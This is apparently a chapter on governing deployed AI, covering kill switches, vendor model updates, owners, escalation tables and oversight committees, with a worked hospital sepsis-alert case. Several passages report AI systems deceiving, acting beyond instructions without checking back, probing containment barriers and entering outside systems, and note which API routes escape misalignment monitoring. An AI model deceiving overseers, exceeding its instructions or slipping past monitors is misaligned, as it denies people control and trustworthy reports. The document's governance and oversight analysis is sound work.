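OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. The monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks a model for output, the servers check whether the job still has permission and refuse the request if it does not. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions. OpenAI is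 trying to remove this delay.

This design avoids a common weakness because the stop does not depend on each researcher remembering to build one into their own program. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests. That is sensible for training, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. A hospital that copied this design would lose its sepsis alerts whenever the control system crashed, so it would need a working fallback first.

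The 35 seconds cover only the last step, stopping the agent. If the new system had been in place in September, and staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would still have run for up to about 19 minutes, nearly all of that time before anybody knew. It would have run for longer if staff had used their full 30 minutes to investigate. Now that stopping is fast, OpenAI has more to gain from quicker detection and decisions.

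**Continual containment testing.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. Training now takes place behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the document, reports that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages security staff and stops the job automatically. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers.

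Testing with the strongest available models makes sense because a barrier that stopped an older model may not stop a newer one. But even if every escape attempt in testing fails, the rule of three cannot put an upper limit on the chance of an escape, as it can for the chance of an event after a run of uneventful patient admissions, because a newer model may try something that no tester thought of.

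Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. That may change, because in November it began a pilot in which outside assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The most informative results would come from an unannounced drill run by the assessors, with the detection, decision and stopping times published separately.

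### When the vendor changes the model

Most deployers can't inspect a vendor's safeguards, and a change by the vendor can undo a safeguard that worked last month. A filter tuned to one model's phrasing may miss the same dangerous advice when another model words it differently, and reviewers who have learned one model's typical mistakes may overlook new ones. The deployer therefore has to repeat both its control tests and its accuracy tests after a change.

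The deployer first needs to know that something has changed, which it can learn from the model version and settings in its logs. Where the vendor allows it, the deployer should request a dated version instead of a name such as "latest", which can switch to a new model at any time.

A fixed test set can reveal the effect of an update. Suppose the hospital puts the same 500 questions to the old and new versions of its dose assistant. The old version answers 450 correctly and the new one 438. If each version had answered a separate sample of questions, chance could easily explain the drop of 2.4 percentage points. But because the questions were the same, the hospital can compare the answers one by one. It finds that 20 went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. If the update made no overall difference, these 28 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven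 would happen only about 4% of the time. A pharmacist should then read the 20 new errors, because one tenfold overdose matters more than several rounding mistakes.

The hospital should also run the old version on the test questions twice to see how many answers change without an update. It should keep the questions private so that they don't end up in the vendor's training data.

The hospital should run part of the set even when the vendor has announced no update. If a silent update alters 5% of answers, a random sample of 50 questions has a 92% chance of including at least one altered answer. A nightly check of this size takes few resources, but the hospital can interpret the results only if it knows how often answers normally vary.

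The contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model, its safety filters and its standard settings, early enough for the deployer to run the tests. It should also let the deployer stay on the old version until the tests are complete. A vendor cannot warn of a fault it has not noticed, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Only repeated testing gives the deployer a chance of detecting such a fault itself.

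A deployer can also lose a vendor's safeguard through a change of its own. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its guidance for software developers, explains that coverage depends on how the customer's software sends its requests:

| Type of request | Monitored? | Stopped automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, using certain methods to continue a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, using none of those methods | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
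| Chat Completions API | Not by this system | No, though other safety checks apply |

A programmer who switched the bank's repayment agent from the first type to the last, perhaps to make it work with older software, would remove this monitoring without changing any safety setting. The bank should therefore require approval for such a switch. OpenAI also warns that the monitoring can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

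### What AI companies commit to in public

Buyers may also look at the published safety frameworks in which leading AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control over a system. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would score 54%.

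| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice from all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Copying other companies would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk and control indicators, because none of them does it well. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often using words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that has not said how much harm it will accept can't work out how good its controls have to be.

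The frameworks were also vague about what companies would do next. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. This leaves room for judgement in a new field, but outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a promise to consider something. It may also weaken California's law, which allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that break their own frameworks, because it is unclear what would count as a violation.

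The study assessed written commitments, not actual practice, and gave credit for a commitment's presence without judging its quality, so its scores do not prove whether a company's controls are strong or weak. Anthropic ranked first but later took about seven months to discover that one of its models had entered outside systems. The documents have also changed since the assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, now supplements its older Preparedness Framework and addresses models covered by the EU AI Act.

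Deployers get more useful information by asking the vendor directly for figures on the controls they depend on. These include the share of planted violations that the monitoring caught, the longest time a stop took in a drill, and the model version on which the vendor last ran each test.

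## Accountable owners and escalation

A monitoring result is useful only if a specific person must act on it, and with AI people are often unsure who that is. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, participants did not know who would be responsible if a decision influenced by AI harmed a patient. It could be the clinician who accepted the recommendation, the hospital that approved the tool, the developer, the regulator or the wider system. They thought responsibility still existed but had become harder to assign. According to *Responsible AI by Design*, a university teaching page, an organisation has procedures but no accountability if nobody can name the one person who answers for an important decision.

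### What an owner needs

The person named as an AI system's owner needs the authority to switch it off and to pay for repairs. Suppose a hospital names the head of emergency medicine as the owner of its sepsis alert, but only the IT department can switch the alert off and only the finance director can pay for repairs. The head of emergency medicine will then take the blame when the alert performs badly, without being able to stop or fix it.

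The AI system's owner needs written authority to restrict or stop it, and a practical way to do so at night. They also need to know what the hospital approved, because unstated limits are hard to enforce. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner and an oversight body with members from several professions. Before launch, that body approves the intended and prohibited uses, the eligible patients, the metrics and the route for reporting incidents.

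The owner should be able to spend up to a set amount without asking for approval, because many faults cost money to repair. If the provider charges for retuning the model and the owner has to wait seven months for the next budget round, a fault that leaves 50 more patients a month without an alert will affect 350 patients before work begins.

A doctor who works 45 hours a week is at the hospital for only about a quarter of the hours the alert runs, and also takes holidays, so a deputy needs the same powers and passwords.

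The organisation records all this in its inventory, the list of AI systems it uses. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of selected banks by Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, found that inventories generally listed each system's purpose, approved scope, risk rating, dependencies, exceptions to policy, and the people responsible, including owners, developers and validators. For AI bought from a vendor, they might also list the provider and the model version. A few banks still used spreadsheets, which are more likely to go out of date. An entry that names someone who has left is worse than one with no name, because people are less likely to notice the problem. A hospital could send every owner a test message each month and replace any owner who doesn't reply within a week.

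### Keeping the roles apart

| Role | Main task | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Decides how the hospital uses the system, and gets faults repaired | Certify that their own repair worked |
| Developer | Builds and repairs the model | Decide whether its performance is acceptable |
| Validator | Recalculates the figures and tests repairs | Validate a model they built |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the other three did their work | Take over the validator's tests |

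A team that builds a model, monitors it and reports the results has a conflict of interest at every step, and its figures can look too good even if nobody lies. Suppose the sepsis alert flags 250 of 500 patients with sepsis in a month, a sensitivity of 50%. The developers point out that doctors had already begun treating 60 of the missed patients, so an alert could not have helped them. Without those 60, sensitivity is 250 ÷ 440, or 57%, just above the 56% that triggers a check. The exclusion may be reasonable, but it should then also apply to the earlier months the hospital used to set its triggers, and a team is less likely to think of this when the new figure suits it.

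The hospital can reduce the problem by setting the definition of sensitivity in writing and having the validator recalculate the figure from the original records. Owners can have a conflict of interest too. For example, the head of emergency medicine may have argued for buying the software. Automatic alarms should therefore go to the owner and the validator at the same time.

Putting developers and validators in separate departments is not enough to ensure good validation. SR 26-2, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, warns of misaligned incentives between the two groups, but also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the organisation chart. This is partly right, because a colleague at the next desk who reruns the figures provides a better check than a distant department that reads only the summary.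 But the colleague also has to feel free to report a bad result, which is difficult if the developers' manager decides on the colleague's promotion.

Smaller organisations may have to focus their independent checks on the riskiest systems. The banks in MAS's review required independent validation or review for higher-risk AI, and most used peer review for the rest. A clinic with two technical staff can't fill all four roles, but it could exchange validators with another clinic.

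### The escalation table

The hospital has already derived three alarm levels from the harm it will tolerate. For each level, an escalation table specifies who must be told, how soon, and who can make which decisions.

| Signal | Who must know | By when | Owner may decide alone | Committee must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch: monthly sensitivity below 56%, or CUSUM total above 9 | Owner, data scientist, validator | Next working day | Extra checks of inputs and patient records | Nothing yet; the result goes into the regular report |
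| Review: sensitivity below 54%, or a near miss that could have killed someone | The same people, plus the deputy and the provider; then the committee chair | Same day; chair within two working days | Extra screening, suspending the alert on a ward, returning to the last approved version | A new threshold or model version; any temporary limit that lasts more than 30 days |
| Stop: sensitivity below 44%, or a death probably linked to the alert | All of the above, plus the medical director | Within an hour, day or night | Switching off the alert and starting the checklist | Whether and how to restart it |

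These deadlines and powers are invented, and another hospital might choose different ones. The general idea is that the owner can act alone to restrict the system but needs the committee's agreement to relax a restriction or introduce something new. Before stopping the alert, the owner must make sure nurses have started the checklist.

The table also needs a rule for unanswered messages. If the owner does not acknowledge a stop-level message within 15 minutes, it should go to the deputy. If the deputy does not respond within another 15 minutes either, it should go to the medical director, who can then order the stop.

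Sensitivity figures arrive late, so the hospital should add faster signals at the watch level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests several, including clusters of overrides by clinicians, the rate of IT support tickets, unusual processing times and recent software updates. Ten support tickets about the alert in one day would be a good reason to investigate, even if last month's sensitivity was normal.

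### One alarm from start to finish

On 15 April, after waiting two weeks for the last outcome labels, the hospital calculates sensitivity for March. The alert flagged only 250 of 500 sepsis patients, so sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50%. The drop triggers a review-level alarm, and the owner and validator get a message the same day.

The validator first confirms that all the labels have arrived, no patient appears twice, and nobody has changed the definition of sepsis. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 54%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

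Next, the data scientist splits the figure by department. On the wards, the alert flagged 240 of 400 patients, the usual 60%. In the emergency department, it flagged 10 of 100, when it would normally have flagged about 60. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends judging severity by scale, persistence and clinical impact. This fault affects one department, has lasted for weeks, and leaves about 50 more patients a month without an alert.

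On 16 April, before learning the cause, the owner tells emergency staff not to rely on the alert and orders nurses to screen every patient with the old checklist. The checklist should find about 40 of the department's 100 monthly cases, 20 fewer than the alert normally would. The alert stays on because it works on the wards.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists possible causes, including drift, mismatched data, an interface that encourages misuse, heavy workloads and poor training. In this case, the clue is an update the provider installed on 1 March, which appears in the hospital's own record of model versions. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep such a record independently of the vendor.

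The provider confirms that the software now waits for a blood count before it scores a patient. On the wards, nearly every patient has a recent count. In the emergency department, the result can take hours. By then doctors have often diagnosed sepsis, and the software no longer raises an alert after a diagnosis. The hospital's daily tally of patients without a score had stayed normal because every patient eventually received one.

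The provider offers a new version with the old setting. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends preparing a rollback plan in advance for high-risk systems and validating again after any material update. The hospital could return to February's version, but that would remove a security fix, so the owner chooses the new one. The validator tests it on March's emergency patients, and it flags 58 of the 100 who had sepsis. Because this is a new version, the committee has to approve it, and it goes live on 28 April. Nurses keep using the checklist for another week, until the daily data show that emergency patients are again getting scores early.

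The hospital verifies the repair on 15 June, when it has the outcomes for May. The alert flagged 297 of 500 patients overall and 57 of 100 in the emergency department. The emergency department's 57% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which rules out a rate close to March's 10% but is too wide to confirm a full recovery.

The validator closes the case after confirming that the hospital's daily checks now include how long it takes each patient to get a first score. Clinicians have also read the records of about 75 patients who would normally have had an alert (50 from March and about 25 from the first half of April) to find out whether any were harmed.

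*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a format for discussing such cases, adapted from the meetings at which hospital staff review deaths and complications. It covers near misses as well as harm. The review is blameless, but it ends with a corrective action, an accountable owner, a timeline and a plan for follow-up. Naming an owner does not assign blame for the fault, because the owner is the person who must complete the repair.

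### Moving data between provider and deployer

In the March case, the hospital saw only the outcomes and the provider saw only the model, so neither could easily have solved it alone. Their contract should require them to share what they know.

| From provider to hospital | From hospital to provider |
|---|---|
| The date, version and content of each change, before it goes live | Monthly sepsis cases and correct alerts, by department and model version |
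| Test results for the change, by patient group | Examples of missed cases, without names or other identifiers |
| Faults that other customers have found | Incidents and near misses, on the same day if they are serious |
| The logs needed to explain a particular alert | Local changes, such as new laboratory equipment or a different threshold |

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that separate stores of data may limit monitoring across organisations, and that sharing health data raises privacy, technical and organisational problems. Sharing monthly counts avoids much of the difficulty because they contain no patient records. A small hospital with 50 sepsis cases a month would probably miss a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, but if 20 such hospitals sent their counts to the provider, the combined figure would have a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points.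 The hospitals would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis, and the provider would have to allow for their different thresholds.

*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how South Korea's central insurance-claims and safety-monitoring systems could let regulators or hospitals look for problems across the population without giving developers unrestricted access to the data. This would help small hospitals with little bargaining power, but a central system also concentrates sensitive information.

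In the US, a manufacturer can agree on a Predetermined Change Control Plan with the FDA. The plan sets out which parts of a medical AI product will change, how, and what evidence the manufacturer needs before each update. A hospital could ask for a copy and prepare its own tests. However, Lee and colleagues note that these plans provide less structure for handling unplanned changes, such as drift in the patient population, so the manufacturer still needs outcome data from hospitals.

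A deployer that fails to obtain these rights may still have to answer for the system. MAS's new guidelines hold financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank should therefore agree with the vendor on how they will exchange data before signing the contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

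### Policy Cards: escalation rules that software can read

Staff can't approve every action of an AI agent that makes thousands of payments a day, so some escalation rules have to run automatically. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes writing them in a policy card, a structured file that accompanies the agent and that both people and software can read. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or requires escalation to a person. A checking program rejects a card that lacks an owner, a review interval or an event that counts as an automatic failure.

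One example is a card for a bank's payment agent:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Detectors | Risk score of 0.7 or more; more than three payments in an hour; mismatched location |
| Targets over 30 days | At most 1% of payment attempts break the policy; staff handle 95% of escalations on time |
| Automatic failures | A transfer without an identity check or to a sanctioned party; an override without two people's approval |
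| Review | Every 14 days |
| Logs | Kept for 90 days |

A second card, for an assistant that sorts patients by urgency, forbids the software from diagnosing or prescribing and requires escalation if vital signs are missing or the model's confidence is below 0.8. Its targets are for clinicians to review half of all cases within 15 minutes and to later find at least 90% of escalations justified.

Rules written this precisely are easier to criticise. A 1% target would permit 1,000 violations in 100,000 payment attempts. The three payment rules printed in the paper also leave gaps. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a known payee if all the checks are clean, must escalate a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee, and must not pay after a failed identity or sanctions check. None of these rules covers a clean payment of £500 to a new payee or £3,000 to a known one. The full card may fill these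 gaps, but the checks Mavračić describes concern format, dates and consistency between sections, not whether every case has a rule. A bank should make escalation the default for anything the rules do not cover.

The card also can't stop anything by itself. In the banking example, an automatic failure triggers an immediate review under the card's plan for reversing changes, but other software has to block the payment. Mavračić suggests that either a separate gateway or the agent itself could do this. The gateway is safer, because an agent that enforces its own rules, like a team that reports on its own model, has no independent check.

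Policy Cards are still a proposal. Mavračić provides the template, the checking program and worked examples from banking, healthcare and defence. The examples pass the program's checks, so the format can express rules from very different fields. However, the paper reports no results from live use, such as how many violations the cards prevented, and later work does not report any either. *The Agentic Automation Canvas* (2026) proposes a way to turn project plans into cards, and *Beyond Training* (2026) includes the cards in a classification of governance methods.

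A bank can limit the risk of a new policy by testing it before enforcing it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends running the policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and checking the results on a representative sample of tasks. The log should show which version of the policy applied at each step.

An automatic response can also restrict a system without stopping it completely. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for software that coordinates patients' care, uses monitored outcomes to change how much the software may do without a person, and records each change. At the bank, a rise in violations could automatically lower the limit for unapproved payments from £2,000 to £200 while staff investigate.

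### Measuring whether problems get fixed

The same discipline applies to the people who respond to alarms. Four measures show how well the process works.

| Measure | How to calculate it | The March fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time from finding to decision | From the alarm to the first protective decision | 1 day |
| Time to fix | From the alarm to a repair in live use | 13 days |
| Share of fixes that worked | Fixes that passed a later check ÷ fixes checked | 1 of 1 |
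| Overdue actions | Unfinished actions past their original deadline | None |

The fault lasted 58 days, from 1 March until the repair, even though these results look good. Most of that time passed before the alarm, so an earlier warning would have helped much more than a faster repair. A report should therefore also give the time from the start of the fault, where the hospital can establish it.

Suppose the hospital opens 40 corrective actions in a year and completes 30. Validators check 27 of those and find that 24 worked. The success rate is 89% of the fixes they checked, 80% of the completed ones, or 60% of all the actions opened. The committee should see all four counts, because each percentage uses only two of them. The 89% is also imprecise, since with only 27 checks the true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 96%.

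Average repair times cover only completed actions, so they leave out the slowest work. If 30 of 40 actions were completed in an average of 20 days and the other ten have been open for 120 days, the reported average is still 20 days. Completing one of the old actions after 130 days raises the average to almost 24, so finishing overdue work makes the figures look worse. If the report also lists the age of every open action, completing an old one shows up as progress.

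Owners can easily hide overdue actions by moving the deadline. If eight of ten open actions are late and their owners extend six of the deadlines, a report that uses the new dates shows only two as overdue. The hospital should keep the original deadlines on record and require a reason for each extension. Overdue actions for review-level and stop-level alarms should go to the committee automatically, so that owners do not have to report their own delays.

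## Review by governance committees

During the March fault, the head of emergency medicine could order extra screening without the committee's approval but needed that approval to install the repaired software. The committee's members know less about the sepsis alert than its owner does and see its figures later, but they are still better placed than the owner to make some decisions.

### What a committee adds

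An owner looks after one system, but problems can build up across several. Suppose that, besides the sepsis alert with its 700 false alarms a month, the hospital has a falls alert that produces 600 and a heart failure alert that produces 900. Each owner considers their number tolerable. But the same nurses answer all three alerts, so they deal with 2,200 false alarms a month, or about 73 a day. Somebody has to look at all the systems together to notice the total.

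A committee can also accept risk on the hospital's behalf. The 50% limit on the sepsis alert's sensitivity comes from a decision to tolerate up to five additional cases of serious harm a month. That decision is too large for the head of one department, because the whole hospital will have to answer to the families.

Departments also want incompatible things. Ward nurses may ask for a higher alert threshold to get fewer false alarms, while emergency doctors want a lower one to miss fewer cases. The alert's owner works in one of those departments, so they can't easily settle the disagreement fairly. The owner may also have campaigned to buy the software, so someone else should judge whether it is working.

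### Who sits on it

Most published advice on committee membership comes from healthcare. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed frameworks published between 2019 and 2024, which generally recommended a governing body that includes data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patient representatives. At the invented hospital, the committee has nine members: the deputy chief executive as chair, the medical director, a senior nurse, a ward doctor, a statistician, the head of IT, a lawyer and two patient representatives.

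A quorum is the minimum attendance for a valid decision. The hospital requires the statistician, at least one of the three clinicians and at least one patient representative to be present. If the rule only required five of the nine members, the committee could approve a model with nobody present who understood the statistics or represented patients. If every member attends 80% of meetings, independently of the others, about 24% of meetings will lack a quorum, mostly because the statistician is away. Appointing a deputy statistician reduces that to about 9%. Stopping a system shouldn't require a quorum, because otherwise a dangerous system could keep running when too few members attend.

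The owner presents the report and answers questions, but leaves before the members decide. The validator sends the figures to the committee directly. Members declare any interest in the outcome, such as research funding from the provider or a savings target that depends on the software. Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and a committee can lack any of these. For example, a junior statistician may understand the problem but not feel able to contradict the deputy chief executive.

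Patient representatives can notice things staff miss. If the alert works badly for patients who need an interpreter, a representative who has used one may know that these patients often wait longer for a first examination. But a single representative can feel outnumbered, and even two can't know the experience of every group. Representatives need the papers early and in plain language, the right to add items to the agenda, and a summary of complaints from other patients. An employer could give similar seats to staff or job seekers, and a benefits agency to claimants.

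### From technical group to board

One committee can't examine every figure for every system. Hussein and colleagues describe proposals in which specialist subpanels handle different parts of the work under an executive-level committee. For example, a subpanel with IT expertise could lead the monitoring. The hospital could divide the work like this:

| Body | What it reads | What it decides | What it passes up |
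|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review group | Full figures for every system | Whether the figures are right and which repairs would help | Threshold breaches, disagreements and a few reports chosen at random |
| Executive committee | One page on each system passed up | Whether the hospital continues, restricts or stops using it | The largest risks, and any technical advice it rejected |
| Board | A summary of those risks and rejections | How much harm the hospital will tolerate, and whether the committee is doing its job | Nothing further inside the hospital |

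The AI Governance Boards of US federal agencies correspond roughly to the middle row.

Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, proposes a slightly different division. Executives would set principles such as fairness, and a governance body would put them into practice and check compliance. This arrangement risks letting a technical body decide how large a gap between groups of patients is acceptable. That decision is mostly about how much harm to tolerate, so the executives or the board should set the limit as a number.

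Bad news can also get milder at each level of reporting. Suppose the validator writes that the alert misses more than half of the sepsis cases among patients who need an interpreter. The technical group summarises this as "some variation between subgroups", and the executive committee tells the board that the alert is "performing within tolerance". Nobody has lied, but the board does not know there is a problem. Whenever a result breaches a limit, the validator's sentence, including the figure, should therefore reach the board unchanged.

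Duke University Health System in North Carolina had 52 models under a single framework, ABCDS, when it published the framework's details. Hussein and colleagues report that ABCDS has several checkpoints during development and implementation that act as stop points.

A committee that tried to discuss all 52 models in a two-hour meeting would have a little over two minutes for each. A committee with this many models has to rely on a technical group to choose the cases that need discussion. The random reports in the table above let the committee check that choice. Without them, it would see only the problems that the technical group had recognised.

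The number of models shows that a large hospital system can run such a process, but not that patients do better because of it. Smaller hospitals may struggle to copy it. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tended to suit large academic health systems with plenty of specialists. They proposed a five-level scale so that each organisation could choose a realistic target, and they expect a hospital to need a larger governance structure for AI it builds than for AI it buys.

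### A report on one page

The technical group should keep the full analysis, and the committee should get one page that its members will read. The hospital's committee might receive the following page in June, after the March fault has been repaired. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Sepsis alert, results to the end of May |
|---|---|
| Trend in sensitivity | March 50% (46–54%), April 51% (47–55%), May 59% (55–64%) |
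| Threshold breaches | Review level in March and April; none in May (CUSUM total restarted after the repair) |
| Results by group, past 12 months | Patients who need an interpreter: 288 of 600 cases caught, or 48% (44–52%). All other patients: 3,214 of 5,400, or 60% (58–61%) |
| Incidents | March fault: six patients seriously harmed among the 75 whose records clinicians read. May: no serious incidents and four near misses in 10,000 admissions |
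| Control tests | The rule that passes unanswered alerts to the senior nurse worked in 20 of 20 tests. The shut-off drill took 22 minutes; the limit is 15 |
| Overdue actions | Two of nine. The older one, a contract clause on notice of software updates, is 41 days late |
| Changes since the last report | New software version on 28 April; new daily check on the time to each patient's first score |
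| Not known | Why the alert misses more patients who need an interpreter; whether the emergency department has fully recovered (57 of 100 cases caught, 47–67%); how many incidents staff did not report |
| Decision requested | Keep the alert on, and have nurses also screen every patient who needs an interpreter with the old checklist until the team finds the cause |

The intervals stop members from reading too much into small changes. The difference between May's 59% and the usual 60%, for example, is well within chance. The group results cover 12 months because 50 cases a month would be too few. The note about the CUSUM total matters because, if the team hadn't restarted the total, the shortfalls from March and April would have kept the alarm on for the rest of the year, even with normal results.

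Owners have little reason to volunteer what they don't know, so the template should make the "Not known" row compulsory.

The request should estimate how much of nurses' time the checklist will take and how many more sepsis cases it is likely to find, so that the committee can decide whether the benefit justifies the time. About 1,000 patients a month need an interpreter, and if the checklist takes five minutes, screening them all will take nurses about 83 hours a month. The alert misses about 26 of this group's 50 monthly sepsis cases. The checklist normally catches 40% of cases, so it might find about ten of those 26, or fewer if it tends to miss the same patients as the alert.

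Many committees would instead see a dashboard of coloured lights. Suppose the hospital's dashboard has lights for uptime, AUROC, overall sensitivity and fairness. All four are green for the same month, May. Overall sensitivity is above the 56% threshold that triggers a check, and the fairness light turns red only if the month's difference between groups is statistically significant.

That month the alert caught 24 of 50 patients who needed an interpreter (48%) and 273 of 450 others (61%). With so few cases in the smaller group, chance could explain the gap, so the light stays green. If the true gap is about 12 percentage points, the light will be green in roughly two months out of three, and members may dismiss a red month as chance. Over a year, the alert misses about 70 more patients in this group than if it worked as well for them as for others.

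Lights can still help committee members choose which page to read first. Each light should show the number of cases behind it, and the hospital should use a third colour, such as grey, when there are too few cases to judge.

### Five possible decisions

The committee can let a system continue, attach conditions to its use, restrict it, suspend it or retire it. These options have very different effects for the sepsis alert.

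The best available decision is to continue the alert, with the extra screening as a condition. Continuing without that condition would mean accepting about 70 additional missed cases a year among patients who need an interpreter. Restricting the alert to patients who don't need an interpreter would leave the others dependent on the checklist, which catches 40% of cases, compared with 48% for the alert. Suspending the alert for everybody would cut the number of cases found from about 300 a month to 200. Retiring it makes sense only if the hospital has something better.

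| Decision | When it fits | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Results are within the limits | The evidence the members read, the remaining risk, and who accepted it |
| Continue with conditions | The system does more good than harm but has a fault that people can manage | Each condition, its owner and deadline, and what happens if the owner misses it |
| Restrict | The harm comes from one use, site or group, and those people have a better alternative | Who or what the restriction covers, what replaces the system there, and the evidence needed to lift it |
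| Suspend | The risk is above the limit but a repair may be possible | When the system stopped, who confirmed it, the fallback, the tests needed before a restart, and who may order one |
| Retire | A repair is impossible or not worth the cost, or a replacement works better | The reason, the date of the last output, the replacement, and where the hospital keeps the logs |

Every record should also give the reasons of any member who disagreed. If the problem returns a year later, the objection may explain it.

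When a committee accepts a risk, it should also state what would make it reconsider, because people otherwise tend to treat an old approval as permanent. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to document why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The hospital could write that its acceptance lapses if the provider replaces the model, if the laboratory changes its equipment, or if 12-month sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter falls below 44%.

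A suspension can end in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company resumed training this way after its two-week pause in August. It first continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, then restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. A hospital could likewise restart a suspended alert on one ward and check the results before restoring it elsewhere.

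### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had planned to release the model in October and that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against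 unauthorised behaviour. The two are closely connected, because an agent that keeps trying when blocked is also more likely to look for a way around a rule. If the company's leaders had seen only the share of tasks completed, they might have thought the model was ready for release.

Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but the Associated Press report does not name the person or group that made the decision. Jain may have made it or only announced it.

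OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a procedure for deciding whether to release a model with certain dangerous capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) also gives that committee oversight of major model releases.

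GPT-6.1 Astra may not have gone through these steps. The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Under it, deception matters mainly because it could defeat the safeguards in those areas, and the reported faults were not tied to any of them. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of the previous model's alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers and users intend. That evaluation could block even internal use, and failing a similar one could have been enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra without any committee being involved.

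The reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. The Associated Press says OpenAI delayed the release, while CNA says it scrapped the release. In the hospital's terms, a delay is a suspension, which requires tests before a restart, and scrapping is closer to retirement. A published record of the decision would have removed the doubt. But in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for a release decision only for major deployments, so the public can learn less about a model that OpenAI holds back than about one that it releases.

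The case is good evidence that a company's internal tests can stop a product shortly before its planned launch, when commercial pressure to continue is strong. It is weak evidence about committees, because outsiders cannot tell whether one was involved.

### Objections to committees

A committee can start approving whatever the owner proposes. Its approval rate won't reveal this, just as an override rate doesn't reveal whether recruiters are paying attention. Forty approvals in a row could mean that members don't read the papers, or that owners withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. The hospital can test the committee as it tests other safeguards. Once or twice a year, the chair and the validator could put a flawed report among the papers, such as one that leaves out patients whom doctors were already treating, without saying so. If nobody questions it, the committee has failed the test.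 The chair then withdraws the report before anyone acts on it.

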